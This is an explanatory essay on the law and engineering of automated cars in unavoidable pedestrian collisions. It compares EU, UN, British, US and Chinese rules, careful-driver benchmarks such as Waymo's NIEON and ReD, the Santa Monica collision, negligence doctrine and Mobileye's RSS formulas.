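The formula is the car's stopping distance divided by its speed *v*, which gives a time. The car travels *v*ρ before the brakes start to act. If braking force then builds up steadily, the effect is almost the same as waiting for half the build-up time and then braking fully, which adds *v*τ/2. Full braking from speed *v* adds another *v*²/2β. The exact stopping distance is shorter by βτ²/24, about 2 cm, which the formula ignores.

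At 50 km/h, the limit is 13.9/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 s, which matches the regulation's table. Each distance below is the time multiplied by the car's speed.

| Speed | Minimum time to collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 19.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m |

The regulation gives much longer times for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, such as 3.05 s at 50 km/h, because it assumes that these vehicles brake at only 2.4 m/s². This assumption applies only when another vehicle cuts in. When a pedestrian steps out, the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s², even if passengers are standing. The Commission has in effect decided that a shuttle bus should risk making standing passengers fall to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

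The limit applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 s before entering the lane. It applies in all weather, although a wet road may not have enough grip for a car to brake at 6 m/s². On such a road, a car that relies on braking has to start slowing during that 0.72 s, before the person enters the lane.

The rule does not cover A and B because they fail both of its conditions. The time to collision is 1.08 s, well under the 1.41 s limit, and the van hid them until they stepped out. For cases below the limit, the regulation states that "it can no longer be assumed that there will be no collision avoidance". This must be a drafting error, because the sentence only makes sense if it means the opposite, that one can no longer assume the car will avoid the collision.

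Even then, the car may switch from avoidance to mitigation only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. The regulation gives the example of prioritising braking over another manoeuvre. This is close to Davnall's advice, but she requires a justification for swerving, whereas the regulation requires the manufacturer to justify braking into someone the car might have steered around.

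### Hidden pedestrians and pedestrians in plain view

Point 1.4.3 sets separate duties towards people who cross in front of the car. At any speed up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision with a pedestrian who is in unobstructed view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h, a normal walking pace. The point sets no minimum distance or time to collision for this duty.

Taken literally, the rule requires a car to slow down for people at the kerb before they move. A car at a steady 60 km/h covers its stopping distance in 1.64 s, during which a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 2.3 m. If the pedestrian starts further than that from the car's path, the car can either stop in time or pass before they arrive, ignoring the car's length. Someone standing closer can step out when the car is too near to stop, and reach its path before it passes.

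If a pedestrian crosses faster than 5 km/h and the car can no longer avoid them, the car may switch to mitigation on the condition described above. For an obstructed pedestrian, the regulation requires mitigation from the start. The car must reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact, whatever manoeuvre it is performing.

This duty has no minimum distance either, but a car needs some distance to slow down. With the grip and delay assumed here, it needs 13.8 m to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, and 10.5 m to slow from 40 to 20 km/h. If someone might step out only 5 m ahead, compliance is certain only if the car passes the van at 23 km/h or less. Approval authorities are likely to test fixed distances, because the regulation allows manufacturers to take guidance from the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. A manufacturer may also depart from the regulation's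 parameters if it documents its own and shows that they leave no unreasonable risk.

The 2026 amendment is much stricter about valet parking. A car parking itself must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses, cuts in or stands in its path. It may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a maximum speed suited to the car park. Using the figures above, a car that might meet someone 3 m ahead could drive at about 17 km/h. An absolute duty is workable in a car park because driving that slowly is acceptable there. On a street, the same duty would require the car to pass the van in the three-pedestrian case at no more than 43 km/h.

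### The three-pedestrian case under the EU rules

All three pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles, so the 20 km/h rule applies to each of them. Braking in a straight line slows the car from 50 to 27 km/h before it hits A and B, and this 23 km/h reduction meets the rule. The ideal swerve misses A and B and reduces the car's forward speed to just under 30 km/h by the time it reaches C, which also meets the rule. On these idealised figures, EU law does not determine whether the car should hit two people or one.

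The swerve narrowly passes if speed means forward speed alone, but fails if it includes sideways motion. When the car reaches C, it is still moving sideways at about 2.7 m/s, which brings its total speed to about 31 km/h, a reduction of only about 19 km/h. The regulation does not specify a direction for the vehicle's speed. Failing on total speed would be a poor reason to prefer braking, because a car that reacted about a twentieth of a second sooner would pass on either measure. Braking would also fail with 5 m/s² of grip instead of 6, because the car would slow by only 18 km/h before hitting A and B.

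A larger problem is that the rule measures the car's speed but not how many people it hits. The same braking would pass if ten people were standing in the lane. Point 1.4.3 refers to "a crossing pedestrian" and does not cover cases where avoiding one person means hitting another. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, made the broader complaint that a draft EU act on these systems did not take pedestrians and cyclists sufficiently into account.

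The regulation directs manufacturers to devise further scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. It suggests including road users other than the one who triggered the emergency, such as C. A manufacturer might therefore have to analyse the three-pedestrian case, but it would have to choose its own criterion for success.

Suppose instead that C was in plain view, walking across the opposite lane at no more than 5 km/h. EU law then requires the car to avoid C whatever manoeuvre it is performing, including a swerve to avoid A and B. The car does not break the rule if it brakes but still hits A and B at 27 km/h, because they were hidden. It would still have to avoid C if there were ten people in its own lane.

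The answer changes again if C runs, because 3 m/s (nearly 11 km/h) is too fast for the absolute duty to apply. And if A and B had been walking in plain view while C was hidden, hitting them would break the rule, but hitting C at a sufficiently reduced speed would not. Visibility is a reasonable guide to which collisions a car could have prevented by slowing down earlier. Once it is too late to avoid hitting someone, though, visibility is not a good reason to hit one person rather than another, because people matter equally whether or not a van hid them from the car.

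Seeing C also gives the car a reason to slow down before it reaches the van, since C may cross the centre line. For this approach phase, Annex II of the regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" that minimises risk when a critical situation could become imminent, and it mentions both obstructed and unobstructed pedestrians. A car that drives past parked vans at 50 km/h may therefore break the rules before anyone steps out. But the annex gives no speed, so a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether 40 km/h was slow enough.

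After a crash, an investigator would have limited evidence. The ADS must record when emergency operation started, when the car intentionally crossed a lane marking shortly before a collision, and when it detected the collision. These times need only be accurate to within a second, but the whole emergency lasts about 1.3 s. The record must preserve the order of events, so it could show that the car left its lane before it hit C, but not how long before.

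### Personal characteristics and numbers of victims

EU law is clearer about what the car may not consider. If every option puts someone's life at risk, the automated driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". It also may not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside. A planner that favored young people because of their age, as Moral Machine respondents preferred, would therefore be illegal.

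Under the same annex, the car's strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account. This is easy to reconcile with the ban if vulnerability means being on foot instead of inside a car, but harder if it includes frailty. Older people are more easily injured, so a system that minimised expected injuries would favour them if it could recognise them. That looks like weighting by age, even though the system would be using age only to predict harm. The safest reading is that the car may treat a pedestrian as more vulnerable than a driver, but may not compare A's frailty with C's.

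The ban on weighing personal characteristics leaves open whether the car may count people. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members, so a planner could swerve to hit fewer people without weighing anyone's age, sex or health.

A German ethics commission addressed the number of victims more directly. Appointed by the transport ministry, it published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. According to the rule, these decisions depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule,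 however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The last two parts of rule 9 are hard to reconcile. A car that made the ideal swerve would injure C because A and B outnumber C, which looks like offsetting, yet a general program to reduce injuries would produce that swerve. One way to reconcile them is to separate policies from individual decisions. Designers could choose a braking strategy because it injures fewer people across all journeys, before anyone knows who will be where, but the car could not then choose to hit C because that would injure fewer people. On this reading, rule 9 permits the half-metre shift within the lane and probably prohibits the ideal swerve.

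The German parliament put only some of the commission's rules into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option puts human lives at risk, it may not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics. The section does not repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims, so like the EU regulation it leaves open whether the number of people at risk may count.

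### The United Nations rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also suits countries without an approval system, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve members, including China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, while three others abstained.

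Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty of the draft on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A UN official also gave the news agency AFP a January date, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. The formal notice rules out the earlier date in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported in June that the regulation would take effect in roughly one month.

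Under the January 2026 draft of the global regulation, the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and when the ADS cannot avoid a collision it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". These quotations come from *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, which quotes the draft as it stood before experts amended it in May, ahead of the vote. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so it has no equivalent of the EU's 1.41 s or 20 km/h.

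The duty to mitigate does not distinguish between the car's options in the three-pedestrian case. Braking makes the collision with A and B less severe, and swerving while braking does the same for the collision with C. The draft refers to the severity of a collision but gives no method for comparing a collision that injures two people with one that injures one.

The duty not to cause a collision may matter more. If A and B step out too close for any car to stop, it is natural to say that they caused the collision, or that nobody did. C would have been safe if the car had stayed in its lane, so a swerve into C looks like a collision the car caused. On this reading, the UN wording favours braking for much the same reason as the philosophical argument against steering danger towards someone who was safe. But the word "cause" could also count against a car that brakes, if an authority decided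 that the car caused the collision by passing the van at 50 km/h.

Official guidance might clarify such points. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft, due for discussion in September 2026, that is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both regulations consistently.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a March 2026 session in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on audits of safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a safety case. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises the overall standard as at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver.

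The advantage of this approach over the EU's numbers is that a manufacturer can't pass merely by tuning its cars to a few test distances and has to consider situations that no test covers. But two manufacturers could submit opposite policies for the three-pedestrian case, each with a coherent argument that its policy mitigates severity, and the quoted wording would give an authority little basis for rejecting either.

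### Britain's draft principles

Britain plans to use the UN regulation as part of its approval process and to add its own test. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before authorising a vehicle, the transport secretary must decide whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In deciding, the secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft with ten principles on 17 June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

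Three of the principles bear most directly on an emergency with several pedestrians:

- Principle 3 asks vehicles to predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively, with timely action to avoid or minimise harm.
- Principle 6 asks them to improve road safety for everyone. They should seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and to minimise the potential for harm when risks occur.
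- Principle 7 asks them to interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. It mentions pedestrians, children, older adults and disabled people, among others.

Principle 3 applies to the approach to the van as well as the emergency, because a proactive response to a hidden pedestrian has to begin before the pedestrian appears. It supports driving at 40 km/h rather than 50 more clearly than it supports any choice between braking and swerving.

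Principle 6 could be read as an instruction to add up harms, which would favour the ideal swerve. The limit on disproportionate risk does little to protect C because, according to the consultation, it concerns fairness between groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, and A, B and C all belong to the same group. The limit would matter more for a fleet that protected its passengers by exposing pedestrians to extra danger.

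Other principles favour braking. Vehicles should stay under control during unexpected events and behave in ways that other road users understand. A sharp swerve into the opposite lane risks a loss of control and is hard for other road users to interpret. The draft does not rank the principles, so it does not specify what a vehicle should do when minimising harm conflicts with behaving predictably.

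Principle 7 also differs from the EU rule on personal characteristics because it names age and disability as reasons for care. This need not mean choosing victims by age. A car that slows down near a school, for example, makes the street safer for everyone. But extra care for one person can increase the danger to another, as when a car moves half a metre away from a child and towards an adult. EU law would probably forbid a planner from making that move because of age, but the British draft contains no such ban.

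The government considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out, arguing that early deployments would be too small to show whether a fleet had met the target. It also declined to make explainability a principle, saying that other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government has promised to publish a summary of the responses and may still change the wording.

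### The United States and China

The United States had no federal regulation specifically for an ADS when Sidley published its analysis in March 2026, so no federal rule specified what an automated car should do about A, B and C. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's powers over these vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

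The American vote for the UN's global regulation does not change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can give written notice if it finds that it cannot do so. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and the phrase "aim to mitigate" does not meet either requirement. An American rule would probably need a measurable test, like the EU's speed reduction of 20 km/h, and would then have the same problem of ignoring how many people the car hits.

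China also voted for the global regulation and told the forum it was willing to implement it. In January, its representative had said that a corresponding national regulation would build on the UN draft and add further, more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese system.

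## Does comparison with a careful human driver settle the matter?

The UN rules and British law both measure an ADS against a competent and careful human driver. Most people have some idea of how a good driver behaves, but the comparison only partly avoids the dispute over A, B and C. It sets a minimum for how well the car must brake but helps much less in deciding whom the car may endanger. Its result also depends on whether the imagined human takes over when the pedestrians appear or some way before the car reaches the van.

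### Two ways to apply the standard

In Britain, the phrase comes from the law on bad driving, under which motorists drive carelessly if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if they fall far below it. This standard is therefore higher than that of the average driver, who sometimes speeds or glances at a phone. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as drivers who meet it.

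To apply the standard, a manufacturer can build a reference driver model, which calculates how an attentive human would have reacted in the same situation, and compare the result with what its car did. Or it can list what careful drivers do and check that the car does the same. Britain recognised both methods on 31 May 2026 in a proposed addition to the guidance on the UN rules. The summary in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, mentions "reference driver based approaches and behaviour-based approaches". Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply the standard, allowing for national differences.

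The two methods can give different results for the same drive. Under rule 206 of Britain's Highway Code, motorists should go carefully and slowly past parked vehicles, so a car that passes the van at 50 km/h may fail a list of careful behaviours before anyone steps out. A calculation that begins when A and B appear uses 50 km/h as the starting speed, without testing whether that was already too fast. The list's weakness is that it doesn't define "slowly" as a specific speed.

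Somebody has to decide how slow is slow enough, which depends partly on how much delay people will accept for safety. The Department for Transport used deliberative research to explore how the public understands "careful and competent", and it will use the findings in its statement of safety principles. Such research is much closer to the slow deliberation Harris wanted than the Moral Machine was, because participants have time to learn about the subject, hear other views and discuss trade-offs.

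### From hazard to impact speed

The best-known reference driver is in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians. Regulators use it to decide which collisions a car must avoid in situations such as another vehicle cutting in. The calculation starts when the other vehicle's centre has moved more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The model driver then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 s to reach their full deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

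Regulation 157 applies this model only to other vehicles, but the arithmetic also works for pedestrians. Suppose A and B step out 30 m ahead instead of 15 m, the driver starts judging the risk at once, and the tyres allow 6 m/s² as before. The figures below are rounded.

| Stage | Time taken | Distance covered | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 50 km/h |
| Moving to the brake | 0.75 s | 10.4 m | 50 km/h |
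| Brakes building to full force | 0.6 s | 8.0 m | 44 km/h |
| Full braking until impact | 0.6 s | 6.1 m | 31 km/h |

The model driver hits A and B at 31 km/h, or at 23 km/h if braking at the regulation's deceleration. The automated car, with a delay of 0.25 s, stops after 19.5 m, before reaching them.

The start of the calculation matters more than any later stage. A driver who noticed two pairs of feet under the van half a second before A and B emerged would stop in about 29 m and avoid them. Whether a careful driver would have noticed the feet is a matter of judgement, and that judgement determines whether the benchmark is a collision at 31 km/h or no collision.

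At the original distance of 15 m, the model driver doesn't brake in time. The car reaches A and B after 1.08 s, but braking would only begin after 1.15 s, so the car hits them at the full 50 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, A and B would each have a slightly more than 50% chance of serious injury, compared with 13% at the automated car's impact speed of 27 km/h.

The automated car therefore beats the human easily, but even an ADS that took 0.9 s to apply the brakes would pass, because it would still slow down a little before impact. In very short emergencies, matching a human is an easy target for a machine. The EU's limits for pedestrians are stricter because they are based on what the car can do, and allow it 0.1 s to begin braking.

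### Waymo's models of an attentive driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses models in which a driver's reaction time varies with the situation. Waymo (2022) introduced a method of estimating how soon an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent. It is based on the idea that drivers react once events differ enough from what they expected, so their reaction time depends on how quickly evidence of the difference builds up. The resulting model, NIEON, is named for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Unlike any real driver, this one is never tired and never looks away.

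NIEON also has an advantage no real driver has. Slides by Victor (2021) show that it gets three attempts at each emergency (braking, braking while steering left, and braking while steering right), and the best outcome counts. According to The Robot Report, in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, NIEON prevented 62% of the collisions and Waymo's system prevented 75%.

However, NIEON covers only the response to a conflict. Until the conflict begins, its imaginary human driver does whatever the automated car did, including travelling at the same speed. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the emergency response, but it means the comparison cannot show that a car arrived too fast.

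In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), which it describes as a benchmark for a careful and competent human. ReD simulates how drivers update their beliefs, deal with uncertainty and choose whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says it can also show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. That would fill the gap in NIEON if evaluators let ReD control the car during the approach as well as the emergency.

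The research behind it is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. In the model, a driver keeps predicting what other vehicles will do and compares those predictions with the outcomes the driver prefers, such as making progress and not crashing. Each mismatch adds to a running total, and when the total passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

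In one simulation, a car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 s, and the car in front brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 s to perceive this, another 0.6 s to reach the threshold, and 0.2 s to move a foot between the pedals, for a total of 1.4 s. At the shortest gaps Schumann and colleagues tried, responses took about 1 s. Even a driver who braked fully after exactly 1 s would start braking about a metre from A and B and hit them at 48 km/h.

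### Do people brake, swerve or freeze?

All three happen, and which one occurs depends largely on the geometry of the emergency. Schumann and colleagues compared their model with a driving-simulator study at the University of Leeds in which an oncoming car suddenly crossed into the participant's lane. When it crossed at a steep angle, most participants escaped by steering towards the opposite lane, many after braking. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered towards the edge of the road. At an angle in between, the oncoming car headed straight for them, and most participants crashed.

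Participants had the same amount of time to react in all three versions, so the researchers attributed the crashes to uncertainty about where the other car was going, which left no obvious way to avoid it. The model may explain what looks like freezing. Its first new plan often changed little because no manoeuvre was clearly better than carrying on, and by the time the other car's path was clear, there was no room left to avoid a crash.

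This is difficult partly because people can consider only a few options in a second. Schumann and colleagues limited their model in the same way, and it crashed in 82% of the in-between cases. When they let it evaluate ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 52%. A model that imitates human limits is useful for predicting what people do, but there is no reason to build those limits into an automated car.

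An ordinary driver also differs from a careful one. Schumann and colleagues adjusted their model by hand until it behaved like people in earlier studies, including their mistakes. Good agreement with those people shows that the model is realistic, but not that a court or regulator would consider their driving careful and competent, which is how Waymo presents ReD.

The evidence is also limited for pedestrians, since every scenario involved another vehicle. In a Canadian simulator study of cars pulling out at junctions, participants' reactions and collision rates changed significantly once they had met the hazard before. Schumann and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were expecting the hazard, so they used only each participant's first encounter in their model comparison. The effect of expectation may still apply to pedestrians, since a careful driver expects children outside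 a school at drop-off time.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

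The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left into 24th Street, heading north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the southbound lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The NTSB records minor injuries that did not require an ambulance, while the police called it a non-injury collision.

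In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), Waymo says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's summary gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures come only from Waymo for now.

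If they are right, the car had lost about 88% of its kinetic energy by the time it hit her, and the human would have lost about 32%. If both brake equally hard, at between 6 and 8 m/s², the human reacting a quarter to a third of a second later would be enough to explain the difference. That delay is believable for an attentive person compared with a computer, but it is short enough that the choice of when to start timing the human's reaction matters. At 6 m/s², recognising the girl a tenth of a second sooner would cut the human's impact speed from 14 mph to about 12.

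Waymo would compare less favorably against other benchmarks. Its figures amount to a speed reduction of roughly 18 km/h, slightly less than the 20 km/h that EU law requires when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction.

The more serious objection concerns the car's approach. Waymo's statement did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, since the company did not announce ReD until June. NIEON would have started at the car's own 17 mph, which leaves out whether the car was being cautious enough beforehand. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into that question on 28 January. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It mentions a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles. The inquiry will also cover how the system is meant to behave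 around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

The car was within the speed limit, because the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from about 16 mph to a standstill, because √(17² − 6²) = 15.9. If the girl had emerged at the same distance from a car doing 15 mph, it would probably have stopped just short of her. This is only a rough estimate, because the speeds are rounded and she might have emerged at a different moment. But slowing down by 2 mph might have achieved more than the car's entire advantage over Waymo's model human.

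A careful person might have driven past that queue at 17 mph, and many drivers would have gone faster. Others would have slowed to 10 mph on seeing car doors open near a school. The federal inquiry has to judge which of these drivers was being careful, and a calculation that begins when the girl emerges does not help with that judgment.

Both inquiries still appear to be open. In its summary, released on 3 March 2026, the NTSB described every aspect of the crash as under investigation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which covers a separate inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica one but reports no outcome.

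### Sudden emergencies in negligence law

Courts have long had to judge split-second driving decisions. Under the sudden emergency doctrine in American negligence law, a person who faces an unexpected danger and must act quickly does not have to choose as well as someone with time to think. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, treats the emergency as one factor in deciding whether the choice was reasonable. English judges have made a similar allowance for decisions taken "in the agony of the moment".

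*Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, a New York case from 1941, shows how generous the doctrine can be. An armed robber jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver to drive. The driver braked suddenly and leapt out, and the empty cab rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that the driver was not negligent, because nobody could expect calm judgement from a man held at gunpoint.

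The doctrine does not excuse carelessness that helped create the emergency. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, remains liable for speeding even if they brake perfectly once the emergency begins. Some American states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction about emergencies, because the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

The excuse fits an automated car badly. Courts make allowances for people because fear and haste impair their judgement, but the car's designers chose its response months or years in advance. Although they can fairly say that no car could have stopped in the distance available, they had time to think about pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. The exception is easy to apply to an automated car because it concerns how the car was being driven before the emergency. In the three-pedestrian case, it raises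 the question of whether the car approached too fast at 50 km/h.

### A duty in each encounter, or a better record overall

In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, and the law professor William Widen propose judging automated cars much as human drivers are judged. They would compare the car's behaviour in each crash it causes with that of an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human. If the car reduced the risk as well as that person would have, nobody would be liable for its driving. If it did worse, someone would be liable, even if the fleet as a whole had an excellent record.

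Koopman and Widen's main reason is that an average can hide who bears the risk. A fleet could halve the total number of injuries while injuring more children or wheelchair users than human drivers do. People in those groups would be right to complain, even though total injuries had fallen. Human drivers can't defend a careless crash by pointing to thirty years without one, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to give a computer that defence.

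Injury statistics can also miss careless driving that injures nobody. Blad (2026) reported that by January 2026, Texas officials had documented at least 19 incidents in one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some while pupils were getting on or off. A careful driver would have stopped every time, but an injury count would include an incident only if a child was hurt.

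One objection to this comparison is that judging crashes one at a time leaves out the crashes that never happened. If quicker braking saves a pedestrian, there is no injury to investigate and no one to bring a claim. An ADS might occasionally fail in ways that no attentive human would, yet prevent many more injuries than it causes because it is never drunk, tired or distracted. Keeping it off the road for those failures would leave more people hurt. Waymo relies on overall crash figures, claiming in a letter to California's regulator that its vehicles have fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks.

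Both kinds of evidence are needed, because deciding whether to allow a fleet onto the roads requires knowing how much harm it does in total, while deciding whether a particular girl has a claim requires knowing how the car behaved towards her. Koopman and Widen accept that fleet figures are a useful measure of long-term safety, but they object to treating good figures as permission to drive carelessly in a particular case.

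### Applying the standard to A, B and C

At 15 m, the comparison with a human barely restricts what the car does. The Regulation 157 driver hits A and B at 50 km/h without braking. An automated car that brakes in a straight line hits the same two people at 27 km/h, and one that made the ideal swerve would hit only C, at 30 km/h. Both cars do better than the human, so a manufacturer could claim to meet the standard with either policy.

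At 30 m, a human has time to do something, and the models need an answer to the question they seemed to avoid. NIEON's three attempts would include one that brakes and hits A and B, and might include one that steers past them and hits C. To select the best outcome, the evaluator must already have decided whether hitting two people in the car's lane is worse than hitting one person in the other lane. (The automated car could simply stop at this distance, but the same problem arises whenever it cannot.)

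In Schumann and colleagues' model, that decision depends on the preferences its designers gave it, which favor avoiding collisions or reducing their severity, and staying in lane. But the model measures severity by impact speed, as the EU rule does, and its tests involved one other road user at a time. Someone could add the number of people hit to the preferences, but the model's decisions would then reflect that person's view of Taurek's problem as much as any fact about careful drivers.

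A list of careful behaviours gives more guidance. Careful drivers slow down beside parked vans, brake hard when someone steps out, and don't enter the opposite lane unless they can see that it is clear. With C standing there, these habits favour braking. But drivers have such habits partly because people cannot assess several escape routes in a second. An automated car may be able to work out that a half-metre shift within the lane would avoid B without endangering C, and copying human habits too closely would rule out one of the few ways it could do better than a human. The UN and British standards set the safety of a careful human driver as a minimum, so they don't exclude that shift.

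Negligence law does not determine which pedestrians the car should hit. A human who braked and hit A and B would probably escape blame for the manoeuvre, and so would one who swerved on instinct and hit C, because courts make allowances for decisions made in an emergency. Designers who program the car to steer towards C have time to consider that decision, so they would have to justify it to C without that excuse.

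## How can the requirement be written as rules a computer can check?

A court can decide after the event whether a driver did enough to "avoid or minimise harm", but a computer cannot test a recording of a drive against that phrase. Someone first has to specify what triggers the duty, what the car may assume about other people, which actions it may take, how quickly it must act, and what evidence will show that it complied. For pedestrians A and B, the rule might be that if a person enters the car's lane within its stopping distance, the car must brake fully within 0.25 s whatever that person does next, and a time-stamped record of brake pressure must show that it did.

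Existing traffic law also has to be written as rules a computer can check. German drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking driving decisions made by a large language model, writes this rule as a formula, which requires a number for "suddenly". The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car behind. The method uses formulas because a language model may interpret traffic rules in its prompt ambiguously.

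### Safe distance and proper response

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of checkable rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming others.

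The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The gap is safe if the rear car could stop in time even under unfavourable assumptions. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, while the rear car speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only at a set minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is

*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the greatest acceleration during it, *b* is the minimum braking the rear car must then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

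Once the gap falls below this distance, the situation is classed as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The proof works because a collision can only follow a dangerous situation, and the proper response ends each one before contact.

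The guarantee therefore depends on how well the values are chosen. If *B* were infinite, a car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. If *B* is too small, a hard stop by the car in front can cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values.

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different numbers and adds rules of priority. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, while cars have priority on a road with a pavement where nobody expects people to run out. A car with priority must still brake if a pedestrian steps out beyond the safe distance, because it can stop in time. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that, for example against a red light, and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

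A pedestrian who is standing still might set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 s, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they would travel 0.5 m before stopping again. The car must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them. (For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, but the same figures seem to give only about 5 m.)

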